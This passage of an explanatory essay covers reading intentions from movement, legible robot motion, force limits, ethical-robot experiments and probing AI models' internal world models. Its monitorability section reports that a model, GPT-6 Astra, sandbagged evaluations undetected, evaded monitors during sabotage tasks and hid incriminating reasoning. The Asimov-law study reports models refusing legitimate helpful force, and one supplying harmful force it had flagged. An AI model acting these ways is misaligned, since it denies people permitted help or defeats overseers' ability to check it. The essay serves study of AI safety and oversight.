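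Later results are also mixed. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018), observers identified 74% of drinking grasps and 73% of pouring grasps, about as many as a model of the movements had predicted. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (2021) replaced the usual close-up of an arm and an object with more natural scenes. Its first experiment found very weak evidence that people could tell grasping to drink from grasping to place. The second experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their plan before collecting the data. In it, 50 people did the same task online, and the researchers found strong evidence that people could not tell the two kinds of grasp apart.

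These experiments suggest that a grasp often contains a good deal of information about what the hand will do next, but that people use little of it in everyday scenes. So a witness who says she could tell what a man meant to do with an object from the way he picked it up is probably relying on something else she saw or knew. A motion-capture system might do much better, at least for purposes as different as drinking and pouring.

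Even an accurate system would have trouble with rare aims. Suppose a system could tell a sadist's grip from an honest surgeon's as reliably as Cavallo and colleagues' classifier recognised the purpose of a grasp, misjudging 7.7% of each group. If a sadist performed one operation in a thousand, only about 1.2% of the system's alarms would be correct, because the honest surgeons it misjudged would far outnumber the sadists it caught.

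### Robots that show where they are going

Engineers can design a robot to reveal its purpose through its movements, which the people in these experiments weren't trying to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that earlier work had often treated as the same. A movement is *predictable* if someone who already knows the goal would expect the robot to move that way. It is *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the first part of the movement.

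Predictability and legibility can conflict. If two cups stand close together and the robot is to pick up the one on the right, the predictable movement is a direct reach, which at first looks much like a reach for the other cup. A legible movement would swing out to the right early, which is less efficient but soon rules out the cup on the left.

Dragan and colleagues infer the goal by inverse planning, applied to a path that the robot hasn't finished. Suppose the robot has moved from its starting point S to a point Q. For each possible goal G,

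P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to the goal G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting to G from the start. The part in square brackets is therefore the extra cost of reaching G by way of the path so far, compared with the lowest-cost path from the start. The larger this extra cost, the less likely it is that G was the goal. To turn the results into probabilities, the observer divides each goal's result by the total for all goals.

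In a simple example, a robot faces two doors, both four metres ahead. One is three metres to the left and the other is three metres to the right, so each is five metres away. Paths are scored by their length in metres, and shorter is better. At first, an observer thinks the robot is equally likely to be heading for either door.

| The robot's first metre | Probability of the right-hand door | Total distance to that door |
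|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right-hand door | 69% | 5 m |
| Directly sideways to the right | 77% | About 5.5 m |

The second path is half a metre longer, but it gives the observer more information early on. Dragan and colleagues score a path's legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal along the path, with more weight on the early part, where the information is most useful.

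They tested the distinction with videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot or a person reached for one of two objects. Some viewers rated how closely each movement matched what they had expected. Others stopped the video as soon as they felt sure of the target. The results supported the prediction that a more predictable movement can be less legible.

Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the robot could depart from the path an observer would expect. People new to the robot read its goal significantly better when it stayed within this limit, but when it went further, they found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. In a later paper, Dragan and Srinivasa say that generating such movements on the spot in complex situations is still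 difficult.

### A cooperative robot and the right list of goals

Legible motion is useful when a person and a robot share a workspace and need to stay out of each other's way. It is much less useful for finding out whether a robot has a harmful goal, because the robot can choose a misleading path. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deception. A robot heading for the left-hand door could first travel a metre to the right. An observer would then give the right-hand door a probability of 77%, and the detour would add less than two metres to the robot's path.

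An observer who suspected deception could allow for it by assuming that the robot sometimes takes misleading paths. Her calculation would then depend on how often she expected to be deceived, and she could infer less from a path towards the right, even when the robot was honest.

The formula also requires a list of possible goals. Suppose a man is standing just in front of the right-hand door and the robot's goal is to knock him down. An observer who has listed only the two doors will become more and more confident that the robot is going to the right-hand door, and will never consider its real goal. Adding that goal to the list would hardly help, because the robot would take almost the same path to the man as to the door. A robot whose goal was to reach the door without hitting him could make this clear by steering around him early, but only if it had detected him.

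Observers in the experiments on people are also given a list of possible purposes. Cavallo and colleagues told their observers that every grasp was for drinking or pouring, so guessing would be right half the time. Outside the laboratory, the person reaching for the bottle might want to smell it, hide it or hit someone with it. Watson's task would also be easier if he were told that the man with the scalpel was either Jekyll or Hyde.

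### Why harmful aims are hard to test

Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmless purposes that lead to visibly different next steps, such as pouring and drinking. Competition is about the most hostile purpose studied. The volunteers in the grasping experiments had no reason to hide what they were doing, whereas a person who plans to hurt someone usually has one. Some studies of sport have looked at disguise. In one kind, people see a basketball player as moving points of light and judge whether he is about to throw the ball or only pretend to. But a fake throw soon looks different from a real one, while Hyde can make the same movements as Jekyll until the operation is over.

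Researchers can't ask volunteers to injure people in order to measure how the volunteers' hands move. They could ask an actor to operate on a dummy as Hyde would, but his movements would show only how he thinks a cruel surgeon moves. A classifier trained on those movements might miss a surgeon who really is cruel.

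## Whether a robot needs a world model to tell a door from a person

The observers in the grasping experiments were trying to work out what someone else was doing. A robot at a door has the more practical problem of not pushing the door into anyone, and it may not need to represent people to do that. A garage door with a pressure strip along its lower edge reverses when it touches a child or a bicycle, without representing either. A machine needs to tell two situations apart only if no single response is safe in both.

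### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against internal models. In the 1980s, many AI researchers expected a robot to build a description of its surroundings and use it to plan before moving. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) instead proposed building robots from separate layers that each connect sensing directly to action. In one of his robots, the lowest layer stops it when its sonar detects something straight ahead, and the layer above makes it wander. He reported that robots of this kind worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

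Rodney Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A stored map of an office is wrong as soon as someone moves a chair, but a robot that keeps checking its sonar will detect the chair in its new position. The robot also doesn't need to distinguish people from filing cabinets to avoid them, because it should stop for both.

A sonar reading that halts a robot is still a representation in a thin sense, but it predicts nothing, so it isn't a world model. Brooks made a similar distinction. He opposed the objective model that traditional AI required, in which a robot identifies individual things and tracks them over time. In a later remark quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he noted that critics often took him to be against representation of any kind. Richens and colleagues' second theorem supports him on this point, since it shows that an agent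 pursuing only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model.

The door robot's job is harder than wandering around an office. It can't stop for every obstacle, because the door is an obstacle it is supposed to push.

### Limits on force

Factories can let robots touch objects, and even people, without recognising them. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, caps the force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body. The caps are based partly on experiments at the University of Mainz, which measured the level at which slow, steady pressure began to hurt 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

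Engineers then turn each force limit into a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses that collide, with the person's flesh as a spring between them. The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed, and at that moment it holds all the kinetic energy that the collision has taken from them. Setting this energy equal to the most the spring can hold without exceeding the force limit gives the highest safe speed,

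v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Here F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the flesh, m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R is that of the robot. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the values for twelve regions of the body. The specification defines the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 10 kg. The speeds below come from applying the formula to that arm.

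| Part of the body | Limit for sustained force | Highest speed for this arm |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 0.14 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 0.31 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 0.68 m/s |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 0.40 m/s |

A force of 140 N is roughly the weight of 14 kg. The chest and the hand have the same force limit, but the arm may approach a hand twice as fast because a hand is light and moves when something hits it.

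The specification generally allows twice as much force for brief contact. In tests of padded robot arms, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applied a limit of 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N after that. According to *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022), the specification distinguishes the two kinds of contact in one place by whether the body part can recoil, and in another by how long the force lasts. If a robot briefly pins someone against a wall and then retreats, either limit could apply.

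None of this requires the robot to have a concept of a person. It measures speeds and forces and keeps them below limits set by engineers, who had to think about people, including which parts of the body the arm could reach. The engineers therefore hold the world model, much as Dalrymple and colleagues' overseer would. The engineers' model can also be software. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) uses an AI video generator to predict what a robot's policy will do.

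### Where the limits stand now

ISO (2016) lists the specification as current and confirmed it in 2022, but has marked it for revision. Most of its requirements now also appear in the February 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits are the same in both documents. The limits are in an annex that ISO (2025) classes as informative, so they are guidance, not requirements. Work on a successor to the specification began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

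The successor may need different limits. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the specification's limits, but the most that people could bear was above them, and few of those who reached that point had even minor bruises. The 2025 standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the people near the robot are working adults, so it doesn't cover a robot that opens doors in a nursing home.

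The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application, not an arm by itself, can be safe for people to share. ISO's introduction contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. The arm might carry both with the same movements.

### A stuck door and a full kettle

For an ordinary door, a force limit works well. Most interior doors open with a few tens of newtons, so a slow arm capped at 65 N could open them. If someone were behind the door, she would feel a nudge and the arm would stop. It would hardly matter whether the robot had represented her, because she would only be bumped, whether the robot hit her knowingly or by accident.

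The cap applies to the force at the robot's hand, but the door acts as a lever and can press on a person much harder. If the robot pushes with 65 N, the lowest limit in the table, at a handle 80 cm from the hinge, the door can press with 130 N on a person standing halfway between the handle and the hinge. Fingers caught in the gap 2 cm from the hinge could take 2,600 N, enough to crush them, while the robot stayed within its limit.

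Suppose damp has swollen a door frame and the door takes 300 N to open. That is more than any of the sustained limits, so a robot that obeys them will leave the door shut. Engineers could raise the cap, but the door might be stuck because someone has collapsed against it. A swollen frame and an unconscious man can resist a push equally, so the robot can't distinguish them with its force sensor alone. Pushing harder could open the door if the frame is swollen, but it could seriously injure the man.

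Light contact can also do serious harm. Tipping over a 2 kg kettle with a base 16 cm wide takes only about 8 N if the push lands 20 cm up and the kettle doesn't slide. That is an eighth of the force limit for contact with a face, and the water may be boiling. George Pappas, an engineer quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), makes the same point about pouring: hot water is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. His colleague Alexander Robey says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

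More rules would help in each of these cases. The specification already bans sharp surfaces on the robot, as *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes, and an engineer could add a rule about kettles. But each rule covers only a danger that somebody has thought of, and the robot needs a way to detect when the rule applies.

### A robot that simulates its options first

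A force limit can restrain a robot but can't make it step in to help. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that could step in, by giving it a simulation of itself and its surroundings. They used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The first, called A, had to cross an arena to reach a goal without entering a "hole" 60 cm square, which existed only in software. The second, called H, stood in for a person. H could steer around obstacles but couldn't sense the hole, and it headed straight for the hole.

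Every half-second, the system that controls A goes through four steps:

1. Tracking cameras supply the positions and headings of both robots.
2. For each of about 30 places A could drive to, the simulator works out what would happen over the next ten seconds, assuming that H carries on in a straight line.
3. The system scores each result for the danger to A and the danger to H.
4. If H is equally safe whatever A does, A takes an action that is safe for itself. If not, A takes the action that is least dangerous for H, even at some risk to itself.

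The number 30 comes from the speed of the simulator, which ran on a laptop about 600 times faster than real time. In half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of events, or 30 futures of ten seconds each.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with four options, where 0 is safe and 10 is fatal.

| What the robot does | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
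| Goes ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Goes straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Goes ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stands still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The robot goes right and bumps into the person. A rule against touching people would have ruled out the only option that saves her, and a robot that halted whenever someone came near would have let her fall. Bumping into someone is harmful in most situations, but here it is a rescue because it keeps her out of the hole.

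In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, A left its route whenever the simulation showed H falling in, drove close enough that H swerved away, and then went on to its goal. It succeeded in every run.

The third trial added another stand-in for a person, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. It saved neither in about 14 runs. In a run that Winfield and colleagues describe in detail, A detected the danger to both, tried to rescue both at once and reached neither in time. Winfield (2014) called this behaviour "dithering" on his blog. The successes were partly luck, because small differences in the robots' starting times and positions sometimes led the simulation to detect danger to H or H2 first, and A went after that one.

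A better world model wouldn't have stopped the dithering, since A had already predicted that both would fall. It had no way of choosing between two equally bad outcomes. The researchers could have added a tie-breaking rule but left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

The trials show that prediction can be enough to avoid harm in a simple setting, but not that it is necessary, because Winfield and colleagues didn't test A against a robot without a simulator. A rule in Brooks's style, such as "drive at anything that is heading for the hole", might have done just as well in the second trial. The setting also made prediction easier, since cameras tracked every robot, the researchers had programmed the hole into the simulation in advance, and H was far more predictable than a person. But if the researchers moved the hole, they would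 only need to update the simulation, and the same procedure would find new ways round it.

In later work, the robot had to predict what someone was about to choose. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes a robot that watches which of two buttons a person is heading for. If the person is heading for the wrong one, the robot waves its arms and points to the other. As before, a second robot played the person. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that this version, built on humanoid Nao robots, simulated only a sample of its options instead of a whole grid.

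A robot like this can tell a person from a door, but its predictions don't determine what it will do. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the robot scores each action with a weighted sum of how near the action brings it to its goal, how near the action brings it to people, and whether anyone ends up in danger. If the weight on people's safety were zero, the robot would still predict the same fall, but it would drive past.

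### What Asimov's law did to useful force

Winfield and colleagues had to tell their robot about the hole. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, have learned something about holes, wrists and boiling water from their training data. Engineers have started to use them to plan robots' movements. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) tests whether such models can tell helpful force from harmful force when the two look much alike.

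They prompted the models in two ways. In the first, the model saw a picture with the robot's axes drawn on it and had to supply a *wrench* (six numbers for the push and twist along each axis) and how long to apply it. In the second, the model estimated an object's physical properties and worked out how hard to grip. Each helpful request was paired with a harmful one involving the same part of the body. With the wrench prompt, the helpful requests included setting a dislocated wrist, massaging a neck and making the first cut in a man's stomach operation. The harmful ones were breaking the wrist, strangling the neck and stabbing the man.

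Xie and colleagues sent each request to three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini, with and without an added instruction. The instruction quoted the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and told the model to stop if it might be about to break this law.

| Share of requests that produced a forceful plan | Without the law | With the law |
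|---|---|---|
| Wrench, harmful requests | 53% | 19% |
| Wrench, helpful requests | 50% | 38% |
| Grip, harmful requests | 67% | 1.7% |
| Grip, helpful requests | 91% | 45% |

Without the law, the models planned a wrench about as often for harmful requests as for helpful ones. With it, they were twice as likely to plan one for a helpful request as for a harmful one. For gripping, the law cut harmful plans to one in 60 but also halved the helpful ones. That drop varied widely by model. GPT-4.1 Mini still planned every helpful grip, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 73% to none. The effect on helpful plans also varied by task. In the wrench tests, plans for the stomach incision fell from 49% to 30%, while plans for the neck massage stayed at 33%.

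The wording of the instruction may explain why the models refused, even if they could tell setting a wrist from breaking one. Setting a dislocated wrist hurts and can go wrong, and the models were told to stop if there was any potential for injury, so a model that understood the situation perfectly might still stop. Leaving the wrist dislocated also allows harm through inaction, but the instruction offered no way to act on that half of the law. The models could only plan the movement or refuse, whereas Winfield's robot could compare standing still with its other options.

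The models also did not always act on the dangers they recognised. With the law in place, they flagged 71% of the harmful wrench requests as harmful. In 42% of those flagged cases, the model still supplied a wrench, though sometimes a weak one. All of these cases came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. This resembles the door robot whose screen reads "person detected" while its controller does not use the detector's output.

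The study is a limited test of world models. A plan counted as helpful if it was forceful enough, whether or not it would have set the wrist, and no robot carried out any of the plans. Since the paired requests used the same picture, a model could get the answer right from the word "break" alone. All three models are also well behind today's. Xie and colleagues think robots should have safeguards, but they point out that a robot caring for old people at night would have to massage and adjust wrists and necks, which a robot that refuses all forceful contact can't do.

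### Recognising danger in a scene

The wording of a request often doesn't show that carrying it out would be dangerous. "Put the pan down" is harmless unless a child's hand is on the counter, and a robot has to work that out from what it sees. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how models handle such dangers. The second version, described in *ASIMOV Benchmark v2*, uses accounts of injuries and lists of safety constraints to create realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. The tests check whether a model notices the risk, reasons about it correctly and intervenes.

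On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released a new set of robot models and a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 watches the room and plans the task, and a second model turns its instructions into motor commands. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the test measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the second model, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. This is closer to what a robot must do at a door than a picture quiz is, because the planner has to use what it recognises.

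The results are harder to judge. Parada's announcement for Google, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, claims better results than the previous version and other leading models on two safety tests, one on following safety instructions and one on noticing people nearby. It gives no scores and refers readers to a separate safety report. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) reports "significant gains" on these and other tests. A robot could improve significantly and still miss one person in ten, so these claims don't settle whether anyone should rely on the model near a door. They also come from the company that built both the models and the tests.

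Parada says the model can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. To do this, the robot has to represent a person but not predict what a push would do to her, so Brooks would have had few objections. Stopping is a sensible rule for a robot stacking shelves, but a robot helping someone out of bed has to come close, so it needs to predict which movements would hurt.

Google DeepMind combines recognition with other safeguards. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. A force limit still works when the camera misses somebody, and a model that recognises a kettle can prevent a scald that a force limit would not. The arrangement is weakest where one situation defeats both layers, such as a closed door, which hides anyone behind it from the camera and multiplies the robot's force near the hinge.

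A robot with a good enough world model might work out that someone could be behind a door, and knock. An engineer could also program every robot to knock at every door and wait ten seconds, which requires no world model. But if someone has collapsed against the door, neither robot will get an answer, and only a robot that can consider why the door is stuck has a reason to call for help before it pushes harder.

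## Whether an AI model's picture of the world can be read

Suppose a robot finds a door stuck, pushes harder and injures a man who had collapsed behind it. Its engineer wants to know whether the robot had represented the possibility that someone was there. Neither the command log nor footage from a camera in the corridor would show this. If a language model plans the robot's movements, she can also examine the reasoning the model wrote before it acted and the numbers inside the model while it was running.

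### What a model writes before it acts

A language model's *stated reasoning*, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes before acting. The injury looks accidental if the planner wrote "the frame is probably swollen", but knowing if it wrote "someone may be lying there, but I need to get through".

Stated reasoning is itself an output, so it raises the same worry as the pumper's claim that he was only doing his job. But the pumper answers afterwards, whereas a model writes its reasoning first and can use it to choose what to do. If a task is too hard for the model without written steps, the steps have to be in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) turns this into a condition for catching misbehaviour. Whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action that requires reasoning, its text must contain the incriminating part in a form readable by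 a *monitor*, a person or another AI model that checks for misbehaviour.

The condition fails if the model reasons in a code or doesn't write its reasoning down. It also covers only actions that require reasoning, and pushing a door harder requires very little.

The same paper distinguishes this property, *monitorability*, from *faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) makes the same distinction. A planner might write "there is a man behind the door" and then push because of a fixed rule that takes no account of him. The sentence would be a poor explanation of the push, but the engineer could still learn from it that the planner had registered the man.

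*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical condition. Let X be the prompt, Z the stated reasoning and O the model's final action. Monitoring the reasoning can help only if

I(Z; O | X) > 0

The *conditional mutual information* measures how much the reasoning reveals about the action to someone who already knows the prompt. Suppose that a robot, given the same prompt, pushes half the time and waits half the time. If it always writes "pushing" before a push and "waiting" before a wait, the conditional mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If it writes the same sentence either way, the value is zero. But even a value of one bit doesn't mean that the text reveals what the robot expected to happen, such as whether it would hit anyone.

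In practice, reading the reasoning helps a good deal. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models that run text through the same layers several times before producing each word. Monitors given only a model's final answers did much worse than monitors given its reasoning. Some prompts contained a cue to a particular answer. In several examples, when the model looped more times, its final answer became shorter and no longer mentioned the cue, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. Its reasoning still explicitly connected the cue to the answer. These are selected examples from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, so they illustrate how an answer can omit what the reasoning shows, but not how often this happens in larger models.

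### When the reasoning reveals less

In earlier research on whether models can control their stated reasoning, OpenAI described that reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

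OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease in the standard evaluations, which the card describes as "substantial", according to The Stack. So Astra's reasoning reveals less even without instructions to hide anything.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may have misbehaved less, or its misbehaviour may have been harder to recognise. If the flags relied partly on stated reasoning, the drop in monitorability makes them harder to interpret. OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. In the revision, OpenAI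 also stressed that the card's measurements of *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, cover only reasoning that the model writes down.

Astra's design may be part of the cause. According to Fortune (2026), it uses a form of looping, so part of its reasoning is not in natural language. Several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accused the publication that first reported this of causing undue alarm. TNW (2026) notes that researchers from OpenAI and other organisations had warned in July 2025 that the chance to monitor stated reasoning could easily be lost. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on what it writes.

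### How a probe works

One alternative is to read the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or part of a word. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone can run, each list has 2,880 numbers. A single number need not stand for anything a person would recognise.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a given piece of information in these lists. To build one for the door robot, an engineer would run the planner through thousands of scenes, some with a person behind the door and some without, and store the activations from each. She would then train the probe to distinguish the two kinds of scene by their activations, and test it on new scenes. A *linear* probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs "person" if the total is above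 a threshold. A *non-linear* probe can combine the activations in more complicated ways, so it can find information that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute something that the model never did.

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The activations could contain information about the person that has no effect on the push, like a video file that the robot's controller never reads.

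To find out whether the model uses the information, the engineer has to change it and see whether the robot's behaviour changes too. One method is *activation patching*. She runs the planner on a scene with a person and on one without, then copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the robot now waits at a door with nobody behind it, the copied activations affected its behaviour.

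In 2022, Li and colleagues found that a language model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had developed a representation of the board that causally affected its predictions (recounted in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Nanda and colleagues later showed that a linear probe could decode this representation. So learning to predict moves can be enough to produce an internal picture of the board. But Othello is an unusually easy case because the moves so far determine the whole position, whereas a robot's past movements don't determine whether someone has collapsed behind a door.

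### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent that makes a wrong move lacks the goal or has a mistaken picture of where it is. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a grid drawn in text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step, it chose to move up, down, left or right. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like.

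The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the structure of the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict what was in each square from activations just before the model began its reasoning, and called the result a *cognitive map*. A non-linear probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids it labelled 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The non-linear probe rarely missed the goal, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal, and it often missed walls. Still, even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions.

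With a decoded map for each step, the researchers could check whether a move that was wrong in the real grid would have been right if the map were accurate.

| Density of walls | Moves that were optimal in the real grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
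| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (a maze without loops) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across the grid sizes, 57.9% of wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal. The same distinction separates the walker who wants noodles from the one who wrongly believes that the noodle shop is open, but here the evidence comes from inside the agent.

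The evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it look. Some matches will be luck, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a random move would often be optimal on a mistaken map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, 87% against 82.5% on average. One would expect the opposite if the map accurately recorded what guided the model. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one, so most of those mismatches were probably probe errors.

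Arghal and colleagues suggest that making the probe pick one square for the agent and one for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate squares, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. Their explanation is reasonable, but some improvement was inevitable because more moves count as right when there are more candidates.

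### Plans, and a test of whether the map matters

The researchers also tried to decode the model's plans by training a second probe to predict its next ten moves from its activations. The probe predicted all ten at once because, given its own earlier predictions, it could have extended them into a plausible route without relying on the activations.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
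|---|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Map squares correct | 75% | 60% | |

After reasoning, the next move was easier to decode from the activations, and the grid was harder. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, when the probe got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get them right 0.1% of the time, but that is a low standard, because guessing that the agent would keep going in the same direction would do better. The 66.5% is also less impressive than it sounds. After reasoning, the model has usually settled on a move in its stated reasoning, so someone who read the text would probably do better than the probe.

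The researchers used activation patching to test whether the decoded information affected behaviour. They chose pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal had moved, keeping only pairs that shared no optimal move and that the model had answered correctly. They then copied activations from one grid's run into the other's, at one of three layers. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 attempts.

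The move did change when the researchers copied the activations at every layer at once, either for the text of the grid or for the last token before the answer. This is limited evidence, because replacing everything the model has computed about one grid with what it computed about another is much like giving it the other grid. The researchers attribute the failures to the information being spread over many layers, so that changing one layer isn't enough. They leave open whether the representations they decoded cause the behaviour. So far, the evidence that the model uses this map is weaker than the evidence that the Othello model uses its board.

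### Good performance with a poor picture

An agent can also do well without a coherent picture of the world. In one version of the maze, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. Another version had the key but no door. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

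Somebody who saw only the first version would conclude that the model understood what keys are for. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The prompt may have contributed by explaining how keys open doors. The behaviour doesn't show whether the model falsely represented a door in its way or went for the key regardless. Decoding whether it represented a door would help distinguish these explanations.

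The model did much worse in preliminary tests where fog covered the squares it hadn't yet approached. It revisited squares, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model from late 2025, also backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. Both models' reasoning focused on the next step and largely left out what they had already done. Newer models may do better, but because of these failures the researchers used only grids that were fully visible. Their experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can represent something out of sight, which is the ability that matters most at a closed door.

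### One goal or a finer one

Suppose a better probe could read a robot's goal as well as its map. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there would be a definite goal to read. Their example is a mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese. It may want that piece or any piece, or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. In general, they ask how anyone could tell an agent with the goal described by the statements

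p₁, …, pₙ

from an agent whose goal also includes one more statement, pₙ₊₁. A robot might aim to get through the door, or to get through before the person on the other side can step back.

Behavioural tests and probes both face this problem. Probes face two more, according to Rajcic and Søgaard. Different systems can represent the same goal internally in completely different ways, so a probe that works on one may be useless on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that searches for cheese may be aware only of searching for something yellow, so a probe would find yellow rather than cheese.

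They support the first of these points with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only separated clusters of points and didn't act on anything. The test was also harder than the one in the maze, where the probe read activations from a single model, so differences between models weren't a problem.

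Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead. The granularity problem is real, but an engineer who needs to know whether a goal includes hurting someone doesn't have to settle every other detail of it. She can compare two particular goals and look for a situation in which they lead to different behaviour, as Ward and colleagues' test does by opening a second doorway. This doesn't help when the extra statement is one she hasn't thought of.

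### No sure examples of deception

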